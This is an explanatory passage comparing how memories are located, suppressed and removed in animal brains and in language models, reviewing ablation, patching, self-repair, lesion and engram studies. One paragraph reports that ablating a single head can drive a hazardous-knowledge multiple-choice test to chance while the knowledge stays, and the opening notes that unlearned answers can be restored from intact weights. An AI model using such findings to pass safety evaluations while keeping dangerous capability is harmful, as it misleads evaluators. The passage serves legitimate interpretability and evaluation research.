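When Lee and colleagues changed the wrong vectors, they left the vectors that had learned the 400 answers unchanged. Any forgetting they then measured must have come from overriding the unchanged ones. Someone with access to the weights could restore the answers by undoing the later changes. This is the clearest evidence that a model can stop giving an answer while the weights that learned it remain intact.

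Current unlearning methods may often work this way. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2025) reports that they barely change the weight vectors that encode a concept and mostly suppress those vectors' effects while the model runs.

Lee and colleagues' results don't rule out that location sometimes matters. They ran each comparison with only five random seeds, so they could have missed a small benefit. They also confined learning to a small share of the weights, whereas ordinary training changes nearly all of them. Later experiments with planted knowledge suggest that knowing its true location can help in removing it, and *LACUNA* (2026) provides a test with locations fixed at the level of single weights.

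### Misleading directions

Researchers can also test sufficiency by copying all or part of an activation from one prompt to another. They might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", save an activation, and insert it when they run the model on "The Colosseum is in". If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the activation seems to carry the city. They often replace only the activation's component along one direction, because a single direction may represent one piece of information.

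Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this narrower test can mislead. Suppose that an activation has just two numbers. The first differs between the prompts, but the rest of the model ignores it. The second is the same for both prompts, but raising it would push the answer towards "Paris". Let the Eiffel Tower's activation be (2, 0) and the Colosseum's (0, 0). A researcher copies the Eiffel Tower's component along the diagonal direction, which combines both numbers equally:

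(0, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1)

The second number is now 1, so the model may answer "Paris", even though that number did not encode the city in either prompt. Copying the whole activation would have given (2, 0) and left the answer as "Rome".

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2. They used unfinished sentences about two people, such as one in which Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over some milk. The model should name Mary as the recipient. Changing one direction in a feed-forward block reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 46.7%. After they removed the part of the direction that the next matrix ignores, the reduction was only 13.5%. Replacing the whole activation slightly strengthened the preference. They even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

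Makelov and colleagues also found directions in GPT-2 XL along which changing the activations made the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and these directions failed the same two checks. They then showed that a ROME edit is often roughly equivalent to changing the activations along one such direction. This may explain Hase and colleagues' result, because the edit can make the model use a block that it did not previously use for that fact.

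*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) objects to calling these directions illusions, arguing that Makelov and colleagues' definition would also reject good explanations. In a simple network that Makelov and colleagues used as an example, one unit carries the signal, but removing the part of its direction that the output ignores leaves only 20% of the effect. So failing that check does not prove that a direction is misleading.

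Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments. In the Mary and John task, changing directions in feed-forward blocks produced the expected new answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they consider a failure to find any relevant structure. Makelov and colleagues reply that a single component rarely changes an answer, but that three components with effects of this size would together change it. On the Eiffel Tower experiment, Wu and colleagues have the stronger case. Makelov and colleagues fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, so the direction may do no more than produce one answer. Wu and colleagues recommend testing directions on facts that were not used to find them.

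The dispute is partly about terminology. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for Subspace Activation Patching*. Neither side's argument supports the idea that controlling one answer proves where the model stores a fact.

A sufficiency test is evidence that someone can control behaviour from a site. To be stronger evidence of where a memory is stored, the test would need to fail at sites that don't store it. Suppose that ten layers are equally likely to store a fact, and that an edit succeeds 99% of the time in the right layer and 96% of the time in any other. These figures are close to the average rewrite scores that Hase and colleagues found. A successful edit then raises the probability that the editor chose the right layer only from 10% to 10.3%. Before treating a successful edit as evidence of location,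 an editor should therefore try the same edit in other layers and in a block with random weights.

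## Switching a site off

A necessity test, the reverse of a sufficiency test, switches a candidate site off to see whether the remembered behaviour survives. If the behaviour fails, the site may have held the memory, but the memory may also be intact, because switching off one site can disturb others. If the behaviour survives, the memory may be somewhere else, or other sites may have taken over from one the animal normally uses.

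### Trouble at a distance

Patients often regain abilities in the weeks after a stroke, although the dead tissue does not grow back. In 1914 the neurologist Constantin von Monakow proposed that an injury also temporarily shuts down healthy regions that used to receive signals from the injured one, and that abilities return as those regions recover. He called this temporary shutdown diaschisis.

A century later, a Harvard laboratory found a similar effect by accident. According to Scientific American's *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior*, Bence Ölveczky and his colleagues were injecting rats with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences neurons. With part of the motor cortex silenced, the rats could not perform a movement they had learned. Then Ölveczky accidentally damaged one rat's motor cortex with an injection, and decided to destroy that part permanently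 to see whether that would have the same effect.

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) describes experiments on rats that had learned to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart, each with its own fixed paw movement. A small dose of muscimol in the motor cortex severely disrupted both the timing and the movement in five rats, and stimulating the same area with light did so in five others. Yet rats with much larger permanent lesions there performed normally in their first test, five to ten days after surgery. They had not practised in between, so they had not relearned the skill. One rat failed under the lowest dose of muscimol but pressed the lever as well as ever ten days after a permanent lesion.

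To find out why, Otchy and colleagues studied zebra finches. A finch's song depends on a brain area called HVC, which controls the song's timing and receives signals from another area, Nif. When the researchers silenced Nif with muscimol in five birds, the birds sang within about 20 minutes, but their song resembled the babbling of a young bird. Five birds with permanent lesions of Nif sang almost normally when they resumed singing two days later.

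The researchers then recorded from HVC while they destroyed Nif on the same side. In the four birds that lost more than 80% of Nif, activity in HVC fell at once and came back over the next several hours. Some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and the pattern of activity in HVC during singing was back to normal by the third. Nif was therefore not storing the song. Its sudden loss had disturbed HVC, which then adjusted to working without it.

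Otchy and colleagues call an area "permissive" for a behaviour if the behaviour needs the area to be active but takes no essential information from it. An "instructive" area supplies information or computation that the rest of the system cannot get elsewhere. Suddenly silencing either kind of area produces a deficit. The evidence is stronger for the birds than for the rats, because nobody had identified the circuit that controls the rats' lever skill, so nobody could record its recovery. Rats also need the motor cortex to learn the skill, much as Pouget and colleagues' mice needed CA1 before the first shock.

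Switching off one site can quickly disturb activity across a wide area of the brain. *Rapid and Bihemispheric Reorganization of Neuronal Activity in Premotor Cortex* reports that inactivating monkeys' motor cortex with muscimol changed the activity of premotor neurons in both hemispheres as soon as the monkeys began to have trouble moving.

### An old memory, silenced briefly and for longer

Before 2011, most evidence suggested that a mouse needs its hippocampus to recall a fear memory that is one day old, but not one that is several weeks old. *Dynamics of Retrieval Strategies for Remote Memories* (Goshen, Brodsky and colleagues, 2011) tested this by using light to silence neurons. Light acts within milliseconds, whereas drugs take minutes and lesions are permanent. The researchers silenced the hippocampal area CA1 when they returned mice to the box where the mice had been shocked four weeks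 earlier. The mice hardly froze, which surprised the researchers. The next day, without the light, the mice froze normally.

They suspected that speed made the difference, and compared light during the test alone with light that also covered the 30 minutes before it.

| Age of memory | When CA1 was silent | Freezing, silenced mice | Freezing, control mice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | During the test | 26.9% (8 mice) | 72.7% (4 mice) |
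| 4 weeks | 30 minutes before and during the test | 67.7% (4 mice) | 70.1% (3 mice) |
| The same mice as in the row above, a day later | During the test | 27.6% | 55.5% |
| 1 day | 30 minutes before and during the test | 4.0% (3 mice) | 32.2% (7 mice) |

Silencing CA1 for longer disrupted memory less. The light is unlikely to have stopped working after half an hour, because it still blocked a recent memory at that point (last row).

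Goshen and colleagues conclude that a healthy mouse normally uses CA1 to recall an old memory but can switch to another route within half an hour. That route probably includes the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. After prolonged silencing of CA1, more cells there contained c-Fos than in control mice. Silencing the anterior cingulate cortex reduced freezing to a month-old memory from 81.6% to 53.8% but had no effect on a day-old one. Results from a slower method are consistent with those from prolonged silencing. In *Tracking the Time-Dependent Role of the Hippocampus in Memory Recall Using DREADDs*, a drug acting on engineered receptors in the hippocampus blocked recall after one or two days but not after seven weeks.

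The songbird results suggest another explanation. Perhaps the cingulate cortex can recall the old memory on its own, but suddenly losing CA1 disturbs the cortex for a few minutes. Brief silencing of CA1 reduced activity in the cingulate cortex. Goshen and colleagues found that silencing the olfactory bulbs, another large source of signals to the cortex, did not impair recall, but they accept that this does not rule out a disturbance. On either explanation, CA1 was not the only place that stored the four-week-old memory. It is uncertain whether CA1 contributes anything to that memory in a healthy mouse. The groups were very small, and the review *Role of the hippocampus in systems consolidation of remote fear memory* lists studies on both sides.

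Permanent lesions do not solve the problem. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that they can make other regions degenerate, and that an animal's recovery can mean either that it never needed the area or that another area has compensated. *Methods matter* describes a clear case of compensation in eye movements. The frontal eye field and the superior colliculus can each start a rapid eye movement. An animal that loses one of them has trouble only for a while, but the trouble lasts if it loses both.

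The size of the silenced area also affects the result. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* warns that silencing tissue beyond the target exaggerates the target's importance, while leaving part of the target active can hide it.

### Zero, average or another input

Researchers usually ablate a component of a language model by replacing its output while the model runs. Each common choice of replacement creates its own disturbance. Suppose that one number in a component's output is 4 for half of all prompts and 6 for the other half.

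- **Zero ablation** sets the number to 0, which no prompt produces. It also removes the 4 that later layers receive whatever the prompt is, so the model may fail because it has lost this constant and not because it has lost any information.
- **Mean ablation** sets the number to its average, 5. This keeps the constant part and removes only what varies between prompts, but no prompt produces a 5 either.
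- **Resample ablation** copies the number from a run on another prompt, so it is always a genuine 4 or 6. The rest of the model is still processing the original prompt, however, and the combination may never occur naturally. The copied value can also bring in wrong information. One from "The Colosseum is in" may push the model towards "Rome" as well as taking support away from "Paris".

Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured one of these disturbances in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. Before a model computes its scores, it rescales its final vector to a standard size. If an ablation shrinks that vector, the rescaling enlarges what remains. For one attention head in a small model, at the tokens where the head contributed most, ablation had this effect 91% of the time with resampling, 99% with averages and 100% with zeros. For another head, which had been supporting the correct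 token, zero ablation could raise that token's score. Rushing and Nanda suggest avoiding zeros or holding the rescaling fixed during the ablation.

A practical drawback of resampling is that the result depends on which other prompt supplies the value. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, used 15 alternative prompts for each ablation because single replacements gave very different results.

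### How a model makes up a loss

McGrath and colleagues measured the importance of each layer in two ways, using 1,209 factual prompts and a 32-layer model with 7 billion weights. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how much that score changes when researchers ablate the layer and let all later layers respond. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though it should be at least as large because ablation should also deprive later layers of information they use.

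The reason is self-repair, in which later components make up for the ablated one within the same computation. Suppose that a component adds 2.0 to the score for "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in", but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.6. Then

self-repair = 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4

share made up = 1.4 ÷ 2.0 = 70%

The following invented figures show where the 1.4 might come from.

| Contribution to the score for "Paris" | Before | After | Change |
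|---|---|---|---|
| The ablated component | 2.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| A later attention head | 0.3 | 0.8 | +0.5 |
| A late feed-forward block | −0.9 | −0.2 | +0.7 |
| Rescaling of the final vector | 0.0 | 0.2 | +0.2 |
| Everything else | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Total | 9.4 | 8.8 | −0.6 |

If "Rome" scores 8.5, the model still answers "Paris". Without self-repair, the score for "Paris" would have dropped to 7.4, below the score for "Rome", and the answer would have changed. As with the ten rows in the earlier example, recording only the answer would hide the component's contribution.

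Only the attention head in this table takes over any of the lost work. The feed-forward block had been suppressing the leading answer, and it suppresses that answer less when the answer has less support. McGrath and colleagues found both kinds of response, which together restored about 70% of the lost score in the middle layers. Later attention contributed more to this recovery after early ablations, and feed-forward blocks contributed nearly all of it by layer 23.

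McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training. Dropout might teach a network to cope with losses, and earlier researchers had attributed self-repair to it, but something else must be the cause, at least in that model.

Rushing and Nanda extended the work to single attention heads, several families of models and ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers but erratic. The same head might be almost fully compensated at one token and not at all at the next, and sometimes the model did better without it. They attribute very roughly 30% of the effect to rescaling alone. If S and S′ are the sizes of the final vector before and after the ablation, and no later component responds, then

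change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × old score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the old score is 20, the lost direct effect is 2.0, and the vector shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02, the score changes by 0.40 − 2.04 = −1.64. The drop is 0.36 smaller than the lost direct effect because of arithmetic that has nothing to do with the fact.

A few neurons in the last feed-forward block often account for much of the remaining compensation, but they vary from prompt to prompt. For one head, no neuron ranked among the ten strongest compensators for more than 16% of the tokens examined. A researcher therefore cannot identify the compensating neurons once and ablate them along with the head in every later test.

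Why models do this is unclear. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that many heads can do the same job, and that the earliest one to do it normally produces a signal that keeps later heads from repeating it. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the job. Some of their experiments fit this idea, but certain basic heads, such as those that look up the previous token, do not seem to have replacements.

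Because self-repair is usually partial, Rushing and Nanda think ablation can still separate important components from unimportant ones. It is likely to misclassify only borderline components.

### Ablating a skill

Self-repair also bears on the search for attention heads that a skill depends on. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads. Choosing the five most important ones by ablating every head in turn, then repeating this for each choice, takes 5,120 tests. Bair and colleagues ablate random groups of heads instead, and fit a simple equation to the results:

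score = baseline + sum of x for each ablated head + error

Here x is the change in score from losing that head. If only a few heads matter, most values of x are zero, and 100 to 400 tests can be enough to find the nonzero ones. This technique, called compressed sensing, recovers a few large signals from a small number of mixed measurements.

They then ablated the top five heads for each skill. The losses below are in percentage points.

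| Model | Skill | Loss on the skill | Loss on general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mathematics | 40.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Mathematics | 60.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Writing code | 11.7 | 0.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Writing code | 49.0 | 1.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rhyming | 18.3 | 2.7 |

This damage is specific, and in Llama 3.1 8B ablating just two heads caused most of the loss in mathematics. But Bair and colleagues had first set aside "universal" heads, whose loss harms nearly everything the model does. Ablating one of these lowered the same model's scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in coding and 38 on general tests. The ablated model often repeated one sentence over and over, and it wrote a function that checks for prime numbers whatever code it was asked for. A researcher who tested only mathematics would have mistaken this head for the model's most important one for mathematics.

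One study tried to locate hazardous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity in language models. In Llama 3.1 8B, no small set of heads had a large effect. In two smaller models, ablating a single head reduced the score on a multiple-choice test of this knowledge to chance. It did the same to a general knowledge test in the same format, while scores on other language tests held up. The head seems to help with answering multiple-choice questions, so a developer who removed it could pass a safety test built from such questions and leave the hazardous knowledge in the model.

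The equation also assumes that the effects of heads add up. If two heads can each take over for the other, only removing both does harm, and the equation treats that harm as error. The method is therefore most likely to miss the heads with the best replacements.

### Testing damaged models for aphasia

Aphasia is the loss of language abilities after brain damage. In Broca's aphasia, speech is sparse and halting, while in Wernicke's aphasia it flows but often makes little sense. In several studies from 2026, researchers damaged language models and examined whether the results looked like aphasia.

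Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) make the boldest claim, in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They fitted two models to a corpus from real patients, then used a separate classifier to label the output. It recognised the intended type of aphasia in 80% to 95% of cases. However, a classifier picks whichever label fits best, even if none fits closely.

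Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, looked at individual symptoms instead. They zeroed between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix of one layer, in five models with about 1 billion weights each, and used another language model to score 112,426 outputs for 21 symptoms. Attention and feed-forward damage caused symptoms about equally often, in 56.8% and 59.4% of responses. Vague or off-topic text was more common after feed-forward damage, while problems with fluency and word form were relatively more common after attention damage. These differences were consistent across models but small, at one or two percentage points for most symptoms.

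The damaged models did not behave much like patients. They got stuck in repetition in 43.4% of outputs, compared with 10.9% for a sample of people with and without aphasia. They almost never showed the word-finding trouble that appeared in 22.2% of the human texts. Among the texts that experts scored, 50 of the 306 from people matched a classical syndrome, but none of the 255 from models did. Part of the repetition occurred because the models always chose the most probable next token. Replacing weights with their averages instead of zeros gave similar results, so using zeros does not explain the pattern. In a model with 7 billion weights, damage to any single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Self-repair could be one reason, but Roll and colleagues did not test for it.

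In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added random noise to the weights of a 13-billion-parameter language model, layer by layer, and gave it clinical tests of picture naming and sentence completion. A statistical model built from patients' data then used the language model's errors to predict where a person making such errors would have brain damage. They compared this prediction with the real damage in the five patients whose errors were most similar. It matched these patients' damage better than that of random patients in 67.1% of naming conditions and 68.3% of completion conditions, where chance would give 50%. The average improvement in correlation was only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for completion.

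A deeper weakness of this test is that both the prediction and the choice of patients depend only on the errors, so anything that made human-like errors would probably pass, including a healthy person making them on purpose. The result shows that some of the damaged model's errors resemble those of patients. It is not evidence that the damaged layer does what the corresponding brain region does, and Fridriksson and colleagues do not claim that it is.

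A test also shows less when the model is badly damaged. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed the 1% of weights that mattered most across English, Chinese and French. The models' activations then became 60% worse at predicting brain activity in people listening to a story. But in one model, perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 6.75 to about 3.8 million. Guessing tokens at random would give roughly 150,000, the size of the vocabulary. The model had lost nearly all its abilities, so its poor match to the brain is weak evidence of what those weights did. Zeroing weights that mattered mainly for one language was more informative, because the models still worked and the match weakened mostly for native speakers of that language.

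### Compensation with fixed weights

A brain can keep changing for months after damage. Torok, Luebbert and colleagues (2023), in *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics*, permanently silenced some of the inhibitory neurons in a circuit that finches need for singing. The song was badly disturbed for about two months and then recovered, although activity in the circuit had only partly returned to normal. Lashley's rats had a week or more to recover before he tested them, so his results combined the effect of the lesion with any compensation that followed it.

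A language model with fixed weights does none of this. Its later layers respond to an ablation during the same computation, and they respond in the same way if the researcher repeats the test a month later. The researcher can run the prompt with every later component held at its original value, run it again with those components free to respond, and subtract one result from the other. This method could measure the 1.4 in the example exactly. It can't be used in a mouse, because nobody can hold the cingulate cortex in the state it would have been in if CA1 had been working.

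Because its weights are fixed, a model also cannot adjust to the disturbance. HVC adjusted to the loss of Nif within days, but a model's later layers keep receiving the same unfamiliar input for as long as the component is missing. In this respect, an ablated model always resembles the finch under muscimol rather than the finch two days after surgery. The researcher therefore cannot tell a permissive component from an instructive one by waiting, and has to compare several kinds of replacement and check whether unrelated abilities fail as well.

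If a developer ablates a component and then trains the model on other text, the remaining weights can adapt to the removal, as HVC did. A later test measures the adapted model, so the developer can't tell from that test alone what the component originally contributed.

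## Checking for further copies

If a memory survives the loss of one site, another site may be able to support it. Researchers often call such a memory "distributed", but they use the word for at least four arrangements, and each responds differently to attempted removal.

In redundant storage, two or more sites each hold a complete copy of the memory. Other memories are divided among sites that hold different parts, as when the hippocampus represents the box and the amygdala supplies the fear. The ten scattered traces that could explain Lashley's results were parts of this kind. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally's *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001) uses "degeneracy" for cases in which structurally different mechanisms produce the same result, such as the several triplets of DNA letters that specify one amino acid. A memory can also be a pattern spread thinly over many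 units, each of which also helps store other memories.

| Arrangement | After losing one site | After losing half the sites | What complete removal takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | Behaviour unchanged | Behaviour unchanged | Removing every copy |
| Different parts | One part missing | Half the parts missing | Removing every part |
| Degeneracy | Little change if another mechanism can do the job | Depends on which mechanisms are left | Removing every mechanism that can do the job, including idle ones |
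| Thinly spread pattern | Hardly any change | This memory and many others weaker | Subtracting the pattern while leaving the units in place |

One memory can combine several of these, for example if each of its parts has two copies.

### One fear memory in many regions

*Tissue clearing applications in memory engram research* points out that most engram studies have examined a single brain region at a time, so they could not detect copies elsewhere. Roy, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Brain-wide mapping reveals that engrams for a single memory are distributed*, searched 247 regions of the mouse brain. They tagged cells in ten mice during contextual fear conditioning, in nine during recall, and in seven that stayed in their home cages. They scored a region highly if training activated many more cells than the home cage did and recall activated about as many as training. The score involved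 dividing by the difference between training and recall, which helped to exclude regions that responded mainly to the shocks.

This left 117 candidates. In nine more mice, Roy and colleagues found 88 regions where the same cells were active on both occasions more often than expected by chance. The two lists agreed on about 60% of regions.

They then tested twelve regions with light, using 11 mice with light-sensitive tagged cells and 11 controls for each region. Activating the tagged cells made mice freeze in a neutral box for nine of the regions, including CA1, the amygdala and several parts of the thalamus, a relay structure deep in the brain. Activating randomly labelled cells in the newly identified regions did not cause freezing. Of the three regions where activating tagged cells had no such effect, two were sensory areas that had not passed the screening. The third, the mediodorsal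 thalamus, had passed the scoring but not the check for reactivated cells. Activating CA1 cells caused freezing at 4 flashes a second but not at 20, so a test at one frequency could have missed them.

The nine sites that can each trigger freezing may not hold nine copies of the memory. Activating CA1 cells also raised activity in the amygdala and several other regions, so the light may have set off the same chain of activity from different points. Silencing the tagged cells in CA1 alone, or in the amygdala alone, reduced freezing in the original box. If either region had held a spare copy of the whole memory, silencing the other should have had little effect on freezing.

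Roy and colleagues also used a drug to activate several sites at once. Mice froze more when the drug activated cells in both CA1 and the amygdala than in CA1 alone, and more still when it also activated a third site, in the thalamus. Adding a fourth site didn't increase freezing further, possibly because the mice were already freezing about as much as in natural recall. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether the fourth site stores anything. In MIT News' *A single memory is stored across many connected brain regions*, Roy suggests that wide storage could protect a memory against regional damage. That may be true for some of the smaller regions, but the silencing results don't support it for CA1 or the amygdala.

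### Substitutes that form after damage

A brain may also build a replacement only after it has lost the original site. Zelikowsky, Bissiere and colleagues (2013), in *Prefrontal microcircuit underlies contextual learning after hippocampal loss*, trained rats to fear a box and then destroyed the upper part of the hippocampus. The rats lost much of their fear, but when trained again, they learned to fear the box about as well as controls. The brain could therefore learn this fear without the upper part of the hippocampus, although it had no adequate copy of the first memory.

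To find the substitute, Zelikowsky and colleagues made lesions in other rats before any training. The experiment had 107 rats in six groups.

| Tissue destroyed before training | Rats | Fear of the training box |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | Normal |
| Hippocampus | 16 | Not significantly different from normal |
| Prelimbic cortex | 17 | Normal |
| Infralimbic cortex | 20 | Reduced |
| Hippocampus and prelimbic cortex | 15 | Lost |
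| Hippocampus and infralimbic cortex | 15 | Lost |

The prelimbic and infralimbic cortices are neighbouring areas at the front of the brain. Rats with double lesions still learned to fear a tone, so they could still freeze. The prelimbic result is the clearest, because losing that area or the hippocampus alone did little harm, while losing both did a great deal. The two frontal areas seem to be necessary parts of a single substitute for the hippocampus. They are not copies of each other, because a rat without a hippocampus could not lose either one and rely on the other.

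In *Network supporting contextual fear learning after dorsal hippocampal damage*, Coelho, Ferreira and colleagues (2018) measured activity in 30 brain regions after training to look for substitutes for the hippocampus. They picked two regions that seemed more central in rats without an intact hippocampus, and destroyed each together with the hippocampus. Destroying the perirhinal cortex as well made no difference, but rats that lost both the hippocampus and the retrosplenial cortex, an area towards the back of the brain that helps with navigation, froze significantly less than intact rats.

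The single lesions may have done some harm too, so one area may not be substituting for the other. Coelho and colleagues give the size of each deficit relative to the variation between rats: 0.46 for the hippocampus, 0.75 for the retrosplenial cortex and 1.47 for both. The two single deficits add up to 1.21, not far short of 1.47. Such figures don't add exactly, and each group had only 9 to 11 rats, so the difference could easily be chance. The rats with both lesions did not differ significantly from those with one. The results would look much the same if each area made its own contribution to learning.

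The sites that support a memory can also change without any damage. According to *Engrams and circuits crucial for systems consolidation of a memory* (2017), mice form engram cells in the prefrontal cortex during the original training, but these cells take time to mature. Meanwhile, the engram cells in the hippocampus gradually become silent, while those in the amygdala remain necessary. A search the day after training could therefore find different sites from a search a month later.

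The content of a memory may also change as it ages. In *Systems consolidation reorganizes hippocampal engram circuitry*, Sangyoon Ko and colleagues (2025) found that connections among hippocampal engram cells reorganise over time, and linked this to the loss of precise detail. Mice come to respond to similar boxes as well as the original one. Golbabaei, Coelho and colleagues (2025), in *Neurogenesis-dependent transformation of hippocampal memory traces during systems consolidation*, also attribute the loss of detail to changes inside the hippocampus. So a site that still makes a mouse freeze when the memory is old may hold only a vague version of what the mouse learned, and an experimenter who tests only the original box would count it as a copy.

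### A storage molecule and its stand-in

The best-known case of degeneracy in memory research involves PKMζ, an enzyme that stays active after learning. The neuroscientist Todd Sacktor proposed that it keeps synapses strong. In 2006 he and his colleagues injected ZIP, a supposed PKMζ blocker, into the hippocampus of rats, and the rats forgot which part of an arena to avoid, even a month after learning it. In 2013 two other laboratories reported that mice without the gene for PKMζ learned and remembered normally. ZIP still worked in these mice, so it must have acted on something else.

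These results seemed to rule out PKMζ. But Tsokas, Hsieh and colleagues, including Sacktor, found in *Compensation for PKMζ in long-term potentiation and spatial long-term memory in mutant mice* (2016) that a closely related enzyme, PKCι/λ, had taken over in the mutants. Blocking the production of PKMζ disrupted spatial memory in normal mice but not in the mutants, while a drug against PKCι/λ did the reverse. This pattern is hard to explain if PKMζ was never important. The 2013 experiments therefore showed what a mouse can do without PKMζ, but not whether normal mice use it.

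### Memories that survive the loss of half the synapses

A memory can also survive extensive damage without copies or substitutes. In *Artificial hibernation reveals synaptic engram architecture associated with memory retention*, Lin, Takahashi-Nakazato and colleagues (2026) trained mice to fear a box and to find sugar pellets in a maze. They then kept the mice in a state like hibernation for two days by switching on a group of neurons that induces it. Live Science's *Memory may not work how we thought* reports that synapses in the hippocampus began to disappear within 30 minutes and that more than half were gone within 24 hours. Neurons there also fired about 70% less often, according to WPI-IIIS's *Artificial hibernation reveals secrets of long-term memory* (2026).

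After they woke, the mice remembered both tasks as well as mice that had not hibernated. Their hippocampal cells' representations of places were also intact, which suggests the hippocampus had kept the information and the mice were not relying entirely on another region.

For comparison, Lin and colleagues kept other mice under long anaesthesia and gave them a drug that blocks the strengthening of synapses. These mice also lost many synapses, but they lost their memories too. To explain the difference, the team labelled synapses between cells involved in the memory and examined them with an electron microscope. Clusters of these synapses, packed close together on the receiving cell, tended to survive hibernation. So did multi-synaptic boutons, sending terminals that each contact several receiving cells or branches. Anaesthesia disrupted the clusters. A synapse's size did not affect whether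 it survived hibernation, although neuroscientists usually take large synapses to be strong and lasting.

The clusters are a plausible explanation, but Lin says in GEN's *Long term memory loss secrets revealed with artificial hibernation* that the team has not yet proved a causal link. The anaesthetised mice differed from the hibernating ones in several ways, and the drug could have damaged memory without acting through the clusters. A stronger test would destroy the clusters and leave other synapses alone. Many lost synapses also grew back at the same places after hibernation, and some may have returned before the memory test, so the result does not show that a mouse can recall a memory while half its hippocampal synapses are missing. The surviving clusters might have guided the regrowth.

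Uytiepo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Synaptic architecture of a memory engram in the mouse hippocampus*, seem at first to contradict the importance of connections between engram cells. They tagged cells in CA1 and in CA3, a neighbouring area that sends signals to it, while mice learned to fear a box. A week later they reconstructed blocks of tissue, each containing about 200,000 synapses, from three mice. About 85% of the terminals of tagged CA3 cells contacted untagged CA1 cells, and the share was similar for untagged CA3 cells. Cells active during the same experience were therefore not much more likely to connect to one another than to other cells.

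The tagged CA3 cells had about 1.6 times as many multi-synaptic boutons as untagged ones, and mice that visited the box without getting shocks showed no such increase. Most of these boutons also connected to untagged cells.

The two findings are compatible, because a small minority of connections can still be important. Uytiepo and colleagues counted how often engram cells connect to each other, while Lin and colleagues asked which of those connections survive. Both papers also highlight multi-synaptic boutons. If most partners of an engram cell have no tag, removing only the tagged cells would leave much of the changed circuit in place. The mice in Lin's experiment lost more than half their synapses and kept their memories, so the amount of tissue removed is a poor measure of how much memory has been lost.

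### Which arrangements occur in language models

Superposition is the arrangement in language models that most resembles a thinly spread pattern. A model represents many pieces of information, called features, as directions in a vector space. If the directions overlap, the model can represent more features than each vector has numbers. Some overlap is unavoidable in Llama 3.1 8B, for example, because it has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens but its vectors have only 4,096 numbers. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore found strong superposition in several families of open models.

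A tiny case shows what this does to removal. Suppose that a vector of two numbers has to hold three features:

Eiffel Tower = (1, 0)

Louvre = (−0.5, 0.87)

Colosseum = (−0.5, −0.87)

Setting the first number to zero removes the Eiffel Tower but leaves the other two landmarks at 75% of their strength. Setting the second to zero leaves the Eiffel Tower unchanged and cuts the others to 25%, so neither number represents only one landmark. The damage can be much smaller in a vector of 4,096 numbers, where subtracting one random direction reduces another's strength by only 1/4,096 on average. Related features probably overlap more than random ones do, so removing the Eiffel Tower would still be more likely to damage the Louvre than the boiling point of water.

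A language model also recalls a fact in stages spread across several layers. Losing either the lookup stage or the later extraction stage can stop the model from answering, but neither stage is a backup copy of the other.

Language models can show degeneracy too, reaching the same answer by different routes. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. One route went from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, while a shortcut linked Dallas to Austin directly. Anyone removing the link between Texas and its capital would therefore need to test prompts that might use the shortcut.

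It is less clear whether a model makes a separate copy of a fact for each wording in its training text. When Benz and colleagues traced a fact about the Eiffel Tower, the peak fell in a different layer for each of three wordings, which could mean separate copies or only different processing. Experiments with invented people suggest that varied wording can instead help a model build one shared entry. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) found that models trained on one version of each biography recited the text but mostly failed questions about it. Models that saw several versions did much better, and stored the details in a form that was readable at the person's name.

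The direction of a statement is a better reason to expect separate storage. Models often cannot reverse a fact they have learned, so a model that can answer in both directions has probably learned each direction separately. A tester should therefore assume that the answers to "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" and "Which iron tower is in Paris?" may rely on different weights.

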